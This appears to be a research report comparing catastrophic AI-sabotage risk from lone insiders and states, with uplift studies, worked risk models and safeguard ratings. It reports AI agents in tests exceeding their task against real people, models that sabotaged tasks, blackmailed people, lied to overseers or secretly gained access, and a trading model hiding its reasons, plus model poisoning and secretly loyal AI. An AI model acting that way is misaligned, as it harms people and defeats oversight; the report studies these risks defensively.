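| Nerve | Whatever the motive provides | Probably nothing |

Known insiders rarely seem to have lacked the skill they needed. Davis Lu had worked as a developer for about a decade, Vitek Boden had helped install the system he attacked, and whoever changed Grok's instructions only had to write a few lines of text. But people who wanted to sabotage a system and didn't know how probably wouldn't appear in the record. If there are many of them, AI could matter more than the past cases suggest.

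AI could also replace some accomplices. In the Russian nuclear theft that Camp and Williams studied, managers, chemists and engineers pooled their expertise. A chatbot might supply such expertise, but it could not replace a colleague whose approval the group needs. With fewer accomplices, a saboteur has fewer people who might report him.

### Do access and skill multiply?

Delaney and colleagues argue that a company's internal AI models could greatly increase the damage a malicious insider can do. They treat an insider's own skills and the help he gets from AI as combining to give him the means. Some people go further and say that access and AI-supplied skill multiply each other. A simple model shows what this would mean:

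chance of success = a × s × c

Here *a* is the chance of reaching the target, *s* is the chance of making a change that works, and *c* is the chance that no check stops it. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider has a 1% chance of reaching a model's training data, while an insider can always reach it. Without AI, each has a 20% chance of making a harmful change that works, and AI raises this to 60%. The checks miss 20% of attempts.

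| | Outsider succeeds | Insider succeeds | Insider's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.04% | 4% | 100 times |
| AI improves skill only | 0.12% | 12% | 100 times |
| AI also raises the outsider's access to 10% | 1.2% | 12% | 10 times |

In the second row, AI triples the chance of success for both the insider and the outsider. Because access and skill multiply, this adds eight percentage points for the insider but less than 0.1 for the outsider. In the third row, AI also helps the outsider break in, a benefit the insider doesn't get because he already has access. The insider is still more dangerous, but his advantage is a tenth of what it was.

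The claim fails when skill isn't the obstacle. A labeler who wants to spoil labels already knows how, so s is close to 100% and AI can barely raise it. Access can also make skill unnecessary, since an operator who can change a detector's confidence threshold doesn't need to plant a backdoor. People with broad access and little technical training, such as some executives and administrators, should gain most, because they might previously have needed an engineer's help.

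No published experiment has tested whether insider access multiplies the benefit of AI. Researchers would need four groups working on a harmless copy of a system, one for each combination of having or lacking insider access and AI. They would then compare how much AI helped with access and without it. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average effect of AI takes about four times as many participants, which makes the experiment expensive.

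### AISI's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer networks by themselves by instructing them to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

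A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, which is somewhat closer to an insider's position than an attack from outside. But the ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

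AISI then spent five months preparing a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is well within the $1,000 RAND allows for an amateur's attempt. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an amateur could not normally do.

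The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond. AISI turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers the results a minimum, because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

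These results do not measure insider sabotage. The models had to take administrative control of a network, whereas a data engineer who wants to corrupt a grid model already has the permission she needs. But she has to get her change past reviewers and testers, and no range includes them. The results matter more for an insider whose permissions are too narrow, such as a labeler who wants an administrator's powers. Even then, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

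### Agents outside the test

A simulation can't show what AI agents would do to real systems, but accidents in 2026 gave some indication. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they misused it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents being evaluated did things their operators had not intended. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

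The incident shows that an agent outside a test can do things nobody asked it to do, but not how much an agent would help an employee who wanted to do harm. It also makes investigation harder, because an employee whose agent damages a system can now plausibly say the agent did it on its own.

There have also been deliberate attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services for days after what Engadget calls an AI-powered hack. Neither account explains how much of the work AI did or mentions an insider, so these attacks reveal little about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it.

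### Novices in a biology laboratory

Measuring how much AI helps people requires a comparison group. The best example is the randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which involved 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers disabled.

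Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a sizable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

There were some signs that AI helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

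AI helped novices much more when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and most of its tests were questions with known answers. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most from the models.

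Corrupting a model is computer work, so the second study may be the better guide. However, an insider differs from the participants in both studies. He may be an expert, and even if he isn't, he has manuals, internal documents and experienced colleagues. He could therefore do more without AI than a novice could, which leaves less room for uplift. But he can't ask a colleague how to corrupt a model without arousing suspicion, and he may think it safer to ask a chatbot.

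Both studies are also out of date because they used models from 2025. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Laboratory skill may not improve at the same rate. But according to a later analysis reported in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), such trials understate the risk because hands-on experience matters less than people think. A null result from 2025 therefore gives little reassurance about the models of late 2026, even in biology.

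### Which attackers gain most?

Whether AI helps novices or states more can depend on whether uplift is measured in relative or absolute terms. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% and a state's from 60% to 75%. The novice's chance quadruples while the state's grows by only a quarter, but the state gains 15 percentage points and the novice only three. The state would probably also attempt something far more harmful. Chan and colleagues expect the same pattern in biology. States start with strong capabilities, so their relative gain may be small, but even a modest improvement could matter when combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment.

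Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training could gain relatively more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can recognize a bad answer. Experts can gain too. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialty. By analogy, a software engineer with no background in machine learning might gain more from AI than a data labeler or a specialist in training models.

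AI probably increases the number of attempts (volume uplift) less for insiders than for outsiders, because insiders need authorized access, such as through a job at a defense contractor, which a chatbot can't provide.

Unlike most attackers, insiders at AI companies have early access to the best models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, to test what the models can do. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use these versions.

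This advantage is greatest for cyberattacks and weapons advice, which the filters are meant to block. It matters less for corrupting a model, since much of that work, such as relabeling images or changing a training script, looks like ordinary engineering that a filter is unlikely to block. Public safeguards were also not a major obstacle in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they wanted.

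Elsewhere, an insider may have worse AI than the public. A power company's data engineer has no special access to unreleased models, and her employer may allow only an older, approved assistant at work. Armed forces fall in between, because their staff use widely available models but on networks where the models can also access sensitive data.

### What AI does for defenders

Security teams can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that most of the fifty specialists at a meeting in Washington in July 2025 thought attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals were already making plenty of money with stolen passwords and fake emails, so they had little reason to change. Several participants expected AI to help defenders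 close security holes faster than attackers could exploit them, and expected attackers to put more effort into deceiving people.

That meeting took place before any model had completed an AISI range, and the participants' view of attackers now looks dated. The NCSC has since told organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The participants' view of defenders may be less dated. They thought that too many alerts, regulatory paperwork and the cost of integrating new tools were holding back defensive AI more than any technical limit was.

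Most of this helps against outsiders. An employee's permission to edit training data isn't a software flaw, so no security update can fix it. Against insiders, defenders need AI that can judge whether a permitted change is malicious. The evidence that AI can do this is mixed. AI reviewers caught poisoned data in Lamerton and Roger's experiment but failed in one that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

Using AI can also create evidence that planning an attack in one's head would not. If an insider asks a company's AI assistant for help, every question may be logged with a name and a time. Prosecutors in the OpenAI recorder case allege that the engineer used chatbots, so conversations with AI may already be part of criminal cases.

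Logs of what staff ask AI assistants are probably more useful after an incident than before one. A developer's staff ask about poisoned data and backdoors every day as part of defending against them, so a monitor that flagged such questions would mostly flag innocent people. An employer also sees only the logs of services that it runs or pays for. But an investigator who already suspects a particular change can check what its author asked the assistant that week, which might show whether the change was sabotage or a mistake.

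### Are AI agents insiders themselves?

An AI agent needs access to do its work, so a company may let it read internal files, run commands and change code, often with the permissions of the employee who started it. Pistillo and colleagues, three of whom work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argue that such an agent is itself an insider risk. An AI model with authorized access can do harm, and the US definition of insider risk doesn't require malice, so they call the risk it poses "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

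Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models sabotaged tasks, blackmailed people, lied to their overseers or secretly gave themselves more access. They accept that models may behave differently in real use than in these artificial tests. Most US rules on insider risk refer to "a person", so they think existing programs may not cover AI. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and limiting the harm it could do if both testing and monitoring fail.

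Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, compare human and AI insiders in more detail, looking at how deliberate the harmful act is, whether an outsider directs it, how well hidden it is, when the tendency to do harm began, and how much access the insider has. They warn, for example, that an AI system could accumulate permissions, as employees tend to when they change jobs. An organization could also buy a model that somebody had already corrupted, much as it might hire a spy.

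The analogy is weakest on intent. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a model managing investments traded on inside information, despite instructions indicating that management disapproved, and then hid its reason for the trade. A person who did that would be lying to protect himself. They argue that the model's behavior can be explained without any intention to deceive, because its goal was to make money and the disapproval did not affect how it pursued that goal.

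They also note that most AI systems, unlike people, can't act directly on physical objects, though robots and drones are changing this. It is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, or who should be responsible in its place. AI systems don't depend on social relationships as people do.

These differences affect which defenses would work. Much of what employers know about human insiders concerns demotions, debts, divorces and resentment. None of that applies to a model, and neither does the threat of prison. But a developer can put the same model through thousands of tests before trusting it, which nobody can do with a job applicant. Unlike a bad employee, a badly behaved model may also be working in hundreds of offices at once.

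Calling the agent an insider can also distract from the people involved. If an employee tells an agent to corrupt a dataset, the employee is the saboteur and the agent is a tool. If an outsider hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, the agent is more like an employee who clicks on a malicious link. If the agent corrupts the dataset without harmful instructions from anyone, investigators need to look at how the developer trained it and what the operator allowed it to do. Unless the agent has its own account, all three cases could leave the same entry in the access log, under the employee's name.

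## Are lone insiders a greater catastrophic risk than states?

There is no publicly known case of a sabotaged model causing a catastrophe, so researchers can't compare the risks from lone insiders and states by counting past cases. They have to rely on evidence from older attacks, expert judgment, and arguments about how AI will change what each kind of attacker can do.

### The case for lone insiders

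Only a few governments could run a long sabotage operation against a well-defended military system, while many thousands of insiders can already change the data, code or settings of an important system. Intelligence agencies can watch a few governments closely, but they have no comparable way to learn what an aggrieved data engineer is planning, especially if he has told nobody.

Some insiders may be impossible to deter. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose different policies for states and for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think the threat of retaliation can restrain a superpower's intentions, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so governments should limit what they can do, mainly by keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from them. An insider who expects to die or doesn't care about prison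 is similarly hard to deter, but an employer can't keep the system away from him because he needs access to do his job.

He also starts inside the firewalls, guarded sites and isolated networks that are meant to keep a foreign government out.

AI could supply the skill that such people lacked. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that many terrorist attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that better access to information can overcome both, especially for lone attackers. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security) describes AI systems as in effect a "universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI hacking tools to let many moderately skilled attackers pose threats that used to require a state's resources. These are forecasts, and measurements so far of how much AI helps attackers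 don't test insiders.

Skeptics can reply that few of the many people with access want to cause a catastrophe. Most known saboteurs wanted revenge, attention or delay. A lone insider usually controls one stage of a model's development, and other people control the checks that follow. He also rarely gets a second attempt, because an employer that catches him will take away his access. Outsiders can use AI too, and if it helps them break in, the insider's main advantage shrinks.

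### The case for states

States have already carried out sabotage that no lone insider has matched in complexity. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed how fast the centrifuges spun until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It reportedly ruined almost a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. According to press accounts based on unnamed officials, the United States and Israel built it, but neither government has officially admitted this.

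The attackers needed to know exactly which equipment the Natanz plant used, and they needed programmers, spies and years of preparation. An employee there might have known the equipment just as well, but he would have struggled to do the rest of the work alone. A saboteur who wants a military model to fail only in certain circumstances would face a similar problem, since he would need a copy of the system to test his change.

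In 2017, attackers put the Triton malware into a Saudi plant's safety controllers and shut the plant down, apparently by mistake. In 2020 the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute that it linked to the malware, and it later charged one of the institute's employees. It is unclear whether the attackers meant to kill anyone, but they tampered with a system whose failure could have killed people.

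State attacks can also do more damage than intended. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage around the world. It also hit Russian companies. North Korea's WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage the same year, although it collected only about $250,000 in ransoms. Both worms used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and other hackers had stolen and published. States therefore make other attackers more dangerous when they lose control of their own weapons.

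AI helps governments as well. A government can train its own models without safety filters, give them to experienced teams, and run far more agents than an individual can pay for. If a developer catches one attempt to poison a model, the government can wait for the next version and try again with different people.

The main reply is that these state attacks did not cause mass casualties. Nobody is known to have died from Stuxnet or Triton, and NotPetya's damage was mostly financial. For many years, several governments have been able to do worse. A government that wants to kill large numbers of people also has missiles, and Halstead and Righetti note that cyberweapons are often less effective than physical attacks. On this view, a state's skill is weak evidence of catastrophic risk unless there is some reason to think the state would use it fully.

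### How researchers rate the two

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to attack the integrity of advanced AI models, and they rate insiders as "moderately likely" to do so. States have strong strategic reasons, large resources and a record of similar operations. Insiders' access and detailed knowledge make success more feasible, but the threat of prosecution discourages some from trying. Banerjee and Aarne also rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but with less chance of success. They leave criminal gangs off their list because ransomware and theft pay better.

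The ratings are informed judgments and include no probabilities. They concern how likely an attack is rather than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The insider category also includes people recruited by foreign intelligence services, so the ratings do not show how Banerjee and Aarne would rate lone insiders.

However, they consider states unlikely to spend much effort on merely degrading today's AI models, because there is no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They expect this to change, and the military's rapid adoption of AI may mean that it has already changed in part.

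Halstead and Righetti come closest to estimating willingness, although they studied data-destroying worms released by outsiders. They divided attackers into five classes and estimated the chance that at least one member of each class would launch such a worm within a year if able to. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for estimates. The table gives the median estimates.

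| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The high figures for individuals come mostly from how many individuals there are, so they are weaker evidence that lone attackers are the greater risk than they first appear. Halstead and Righetti put the number of hobbyist hackers at about a million. If each had a one in 200,000 chance of launching an attack in a given year, the probability of at least one attack would be over 99%. If 20,000 insiders each had the same chance, the probability would be only about 10%.

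The estimates for states are much less certain. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered this part of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their own figures for the three stronger classes. They base the figure for the most capable states partly on a single case, NotPetya. One case in 26 years gives about 4% a year, but the same underlying risk could almost as easily have produced no cases or two.

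### Deterrence and attribution

Governments have several reasons not to release a destructive worm, and most also apply to sabotaging AI. Halstead and Righetti list harm to diplomatic relations, possible damage to the attacker's own country and allies, and the waste of rare hacking tools. Those tools could instead be used for spying, which other governments tolerate more readily. These reasons are weaker for heavily sanctioned states such as North Korea, and perhaps for any state at war. NotPetya, for example, was released during Russia's conflict with Ukraine.

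A victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and that a government may be more willing to attack if it expects to stay hidden. Participants at a 2025 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists had a similar worry about attacks by AI agents. Sabotage of a model is even harder to trace, because the victim may not realize that anyone attacked it. Fear of retaliation therefore probably does less to deter a state from poisoning a model than from firing a missile.

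Sabotage by an insider is often easier to attribute than an attack by a state. An employer knows who could have changed a file and may have logs of what each of them did. A conviction can then put the saboteur in prison for years, as it did Davis Lu. But punishment only deters people who expect to be alive to suffer it, and the Germanwings co-pilot intended to die in the crash.

A lone insider without great skill or any wish for war could help start one if his government blames his sabotage on another state. Suppose an administrator with a grudge disables a model that interprets radar data during a standoff between two nuclear powers. His government may assume that the enemy is blinding its defenses before an attack. Investigators might identify him within weeks, but leaders might have to decide within hours how to respond.

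This seems the most plausible way for a lone insider with ordinary motives to cause a catastrophe, but it depends heavily on timing. The same act in a quiet month would lead to an outage, an investigation and a trial. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, reach a similar conclusion about terrorists who try to provoke a nuclear war by making one state appear responsible for an attack on another. They think this could work only in a very tense situation, and even then only if leaders reacted in a particular way.

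### People who want mass destruction

The argument about numbers is strongest if some insiders want as much destruction as possible. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that research on human extinction had examined dangerous technologies in detail but neglected the people who might use them. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who address part of this gap, consider it almost certain that among about 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity because of severe mental illness, extreme misanthropy or an unusual belief system.

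A handful of the world's 8 billion people could have this wish without any of them working on a weapons system. Even if as many as 8,000 people had it, or one in a million, a random group of 20,000 insiders would have about a 2% chance of including one of them. Insiders are not a random group, though. Vetting should remove some of the most disturbed applicants, but a patient person with this aim might seek out such a job.

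Groups can do more than individuals, but their members have to share the aim. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that might unite such a group: that destroying the world will bring about a better one, that humanity must disappear so that nature can survive, or that ending all life is the way to end suffering. They have found no violent group that explicitly adopted the third. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo held a version of the first. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, far short of the apocalyptic war its leader wanted to start.

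Kallenborn and Ackerman find that such ambitions have always greatly exceeded the attackers' abilities. They think existing controls, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons, probably prevent one insider from launching a weapon alone, and they worry more about an insider who helps outside hackers reach an isolated network. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near or medium term, but add that AI may lower the barriers considerably.

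That conclusion concerns human extinction or the collapse of civilization, so it does not rule out a lesser catastrophe. They also describe sabotaging the measures that protect people from an existing danger, which takes much less skill than creating the danger. In their example, a sympathizer inside NASA delays a mission to deflect an asteroid. The apparent tampering with San Onofre's emergency generator is a more ordinary case. An insider who disabled a model that detects faults in a power grid would likewise depend on luck, because a major fault would have to occur before anyone repaired the model.

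### Insiders who work for states

Stuxnet, the most famous case of state sabotage, may also have been a case of insider sabotage. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working for Western intelligence, had helped get the malware into Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by installing equipment that carried it. He worked for a transport company in Dubai and often traveled to Iran for his job.

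Much of this remains uncertain. Some accounts say the malware was in a water pump, but Ralph Langner, a specialist who analyzed Stuxnet, considers that technically impossible. Earlier press reports said an Iranian engineer played a key role. Van Sabben also may not have known what he was installing. If he didn't, he was an unwitting insider in the IAEA's sense, and only the people who sent him were saboteurs.

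North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers as insiders at foreign companies, using false or stolen identities to get them remote jobs. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described schemes that had placed these workers at more than 100 American companies. In one case, a person overseas gained access to files, including data covered by arms-export controls, at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The workers' main purpose is to earn money for the North Korean government. There is no public evidence that any of them has corrupted a model, though some may have had the access to do so.

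Governments can also coerce insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals' most dangerous AI projects, and they write that "well-placed or extorted insiders" could tamper with training data or model weights. They think the prospect of such sabotage could keep the peace, because no state would race for a decisive lead in AI if it expected its rivals to wreck the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If they are right, states will routinely use insiders against rivals' AI projects, though mostly to slow the projects down rather than to cause a disaster.

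A state-directed insider can be more dangerous than either a lone insider or a hacking team. The employee supplies the access and knows how colleagues check changes, while the government supplies expertise, a place to test the attack, and patience. The state does not have to find the employee, since most of the spies Camp and Williams studied volunteered. An aggrieved employee who starts out alone can therefore get a government's support.

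### Executives

The head of an AI company is also an insider, but unlike a labeler, he can hire and fire the people who run the checks, and he commands resources closer to a small state's than to an employee's. Banerjee and Aarne think the danger would be greatest if one company suddenly moved far ahead of its rivals, through a technical breakthrough or because its models had begun to improve themselves. Its executives might then be strongly tempted, or strongly pressured by others, to give the models a secret loyalty. Such models could influence public opinion and government policy on an executive's behalf, including inside the agencies that use them.

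Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as evidence that powerful executives can escape accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because the software in its diesel cars worked much like a backdoor. It recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The software fooled regulators for years, even though a number of employees knew about it. But outside researchers eventually exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and investigators could read the software because it was ordinary code.

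Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the more extreme version of this threat in their 2025 study *AI-Enabled Coups*. Until now, anyone trying to seize power by force has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. That protection weakens if AI systems do their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three dangers: AI systems openly built to obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models. An executive would probably depend on secret loyalties and exclusive access. A head of government could also openly order that military AI obey him personally.

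Whether a coup counts as a catastrophe depends on how the definition is read. The loss of constitutional government could reasonably count as the loss of a vital national function, and a contested coup could lead to civil war. There is little evidence that a coup using secretly loyal AI could happen, because AI with a full secret loyalty remains hypothetical. An executive who wanted such a system would normally need engineers to build it, and any of them could report him. That protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering. Armed forces still consist mainly of people, who can disobey orders.

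The argument about numbers does not apply to executives of leading AI companies, since perhaps a few dozen people in the world run these companies. Most of what researchers know about sabotage by resentful employees does not apply either, because an executive would want power rather than revenge and could influence the investigation. Adding executives to an estimate for lone insiders would hide how few they are and how much each could do.

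### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can show where the disagreement lies. It uses the first three factors in Murray and colleagues' formula, and all the numbers are invented.

successful attacks per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success

Suppose 20,000 insiders can change critical AI-enabled systems. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of attempting sabotage in a year, and 1% of attempts succeed:

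20,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.02

Suppose also that four states are capable and hostile. Each makes an attempt once every 20 years on average, and 10% of attempts succeed:

4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02

Both threats then produce one success every 50 years. In the next table, one or two assumptions change at a time and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Lone insiders | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
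| AI raises success to 3% for insiders and 15% for states | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Only 2,000 insiders can change a critical system | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| One insider in 200,000 makes an attempt each year | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Better deterrence: each state makes an attempt every 200 years | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Deterrence fails: each state makes an attempt every two years | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Skill matters least in this table, although it gets most of the attention in debates about AI. Even if AI triples the insiders' chance of success, they end up only twice as dangerous as states, because states improve too. Changing how often each attacker tries can change their relative danger by a factor of ten or more.

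Estimates of how often insiders attempt sabotage vary widely depending on what counts as an attempt. The nuclear industry list that Bunn and Sagan cite has between four and five possibly deliberate acts of damage a year. If 50,000 people worked at those sites (a guess), that is about one act per 11,000 workers a year, close to the figure used here. But most of those acts were minor, and some may have been accidents. The figure of one in 200,000, from the example based on Halstead and Righetti's estimates, concerns people willing to cause widespread destruction. Their attempts are more relevant to catastrophic risk, although hobbyist hackers may be a poor guide to defense contractors' employees.

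Because the categories overlap, the result can reverse even if the facts stay the same. In the original example, lone insiders make two attempts a year. Suppose that a government was actually behind 5% of those attempts, and that its help raised their chance of success to 20%.

| Kind of attack | Successes per year |
|---|---|
| Lone insiders | 1.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 |
| State-directed insiders | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
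| States without an insider | 0.02 |

Counting state-directed insiders as insiders gives 0.039 for insiders and 0.02 for states. Counting them under states instead gives 0.019 for lone insiders and 0.04 for states.

Most successful sabotage would do limited damage, so none of these figures measures the risk of catastrophe. That risk is the number of successes multiplied by the share that become catastrophic. Few lone insiders want a catastrophe, and few can reach a system that could cause one, so their share might be one in 1,000. Their annual risk would then be 0.02 × 0.001, or one in 50,000.

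For states, the share of successful sabotage that becomes catastrophic depends on the circumstances. In peacetime, a government may design its sabotage to avoid mass casualties. If only one success in 10,000 became catastrophic, the annual risk from states would be one in 500,000, a tenth of the risk from lone insiders. If one success in 50 did, the risk would be one in 2,500, or 20 times that of lone insiders.

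War changes both the number of attempts and the restraint behind them. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts that put the annual chance of war between the leading cyber powers at between 0.4% and 4%. Take 2%, and suppose that in a war each of the four states makes one attempt a year, 10% succeed, and one success in ten is catastrophic:

0.02 × 4 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0008

If the annual chance of war is 2%, the wartime risk of catastrophe from states is one in 1,250 a year, 40 times the risk from lone insiders. The peacetime risk from states adds little. If the chance of war is 0.4%, the risk from states is still eight times that from lone insiders. Lone insiders would match the higher estimate for states only if one in 25 of their successful acts of sabotage were catastrophic, and nothing in the record of known saboteurs suggests a share that high.

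The answer therefore depends mainly on how often a state is assumed to attempt sabotage without trying to limit the harm. If governments always try to limit it, lone insiders could be the greater risk, although both risks would be small. If governments stop doing so in a major war, states are a much greater risk, even if AI helps insiders far more than it helps governments. However, sabotage doesn't add all of that wartime risk, because a war between nuclear powers could be catastrophic even if nobody had sabotaged an AI model.

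## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

An employer can choose safeguards without first deciding whether lone insiders or states are the greater threat, because an engineer with a grievance and one working for a foreign government both rely on an employee's access. Both must reach something worth changing, change it unnoticed, and get the corrupted model to do harm before someone stops it. Some safeguards block one of these steps, and others make people less likely to try.

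The ratings in the table are judgments based on nuclear security, computer security and the older insider cases. No one has published measurements of how much any of these safeguards reduces sabotage of AI.

| Safeguard | Lone insider | Colluding insiders | State-directed insider | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Strong, except within his own job | Weaker, since they pool their permissions | Fairly strong, unless the state recruits someone in the right job | Weak if he can grant himself access |
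| Two-person rule | Strong | Fails if both approvers take part | Strong until the state recruits or coerces a second person | Weak if he chooses the approvers |
| Signed weights | Strong against swapped files, useless against bad training data | Fails if they control the signing keys | As for a lone insider, unless the state steals the keys | Weak if he controls the keys |
| Provenance records and logs | Good for tracing changes, and may deter him | Good unless they control the records | Good for tracing, but he may escape abroad | Good only if an outsider holds a copy |
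| Screening and monitoring | Poor at predicting sabotage | Slightly better, with more people to give it away | May reveal foreign ties, but a state can pick someone with a clean record | Weak, since the monitors work for him |
| Support for staff | Helps if he has a grievance | Helps if they share a grievance | May stop him from volunteering | Little use |
| Independent backups | Strong | Strong unless they can reach both systems | Fairly strong, though a state may attack both | Strong if another organization runs the backup |

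### Limiting access

Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their current job requires, and removing them when the job changes. A labeler who marks trucks can't edit the test images, and a data engineer can't release a model. But the labeler can still mislabel trucks, because his job requires permission to label them.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing knowledge among teams. If one team filters spam out of the training data and another looks for hidden messages, fewer people know what would get past every filter. They admit that this makes the teams less productive, which could lead to worse filters, and that it gives more power to the few people who know how the filtering works.

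The two-person rule comes from nuclear weapons work. In the US version, at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone can reach a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized act. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version, as Bunn notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

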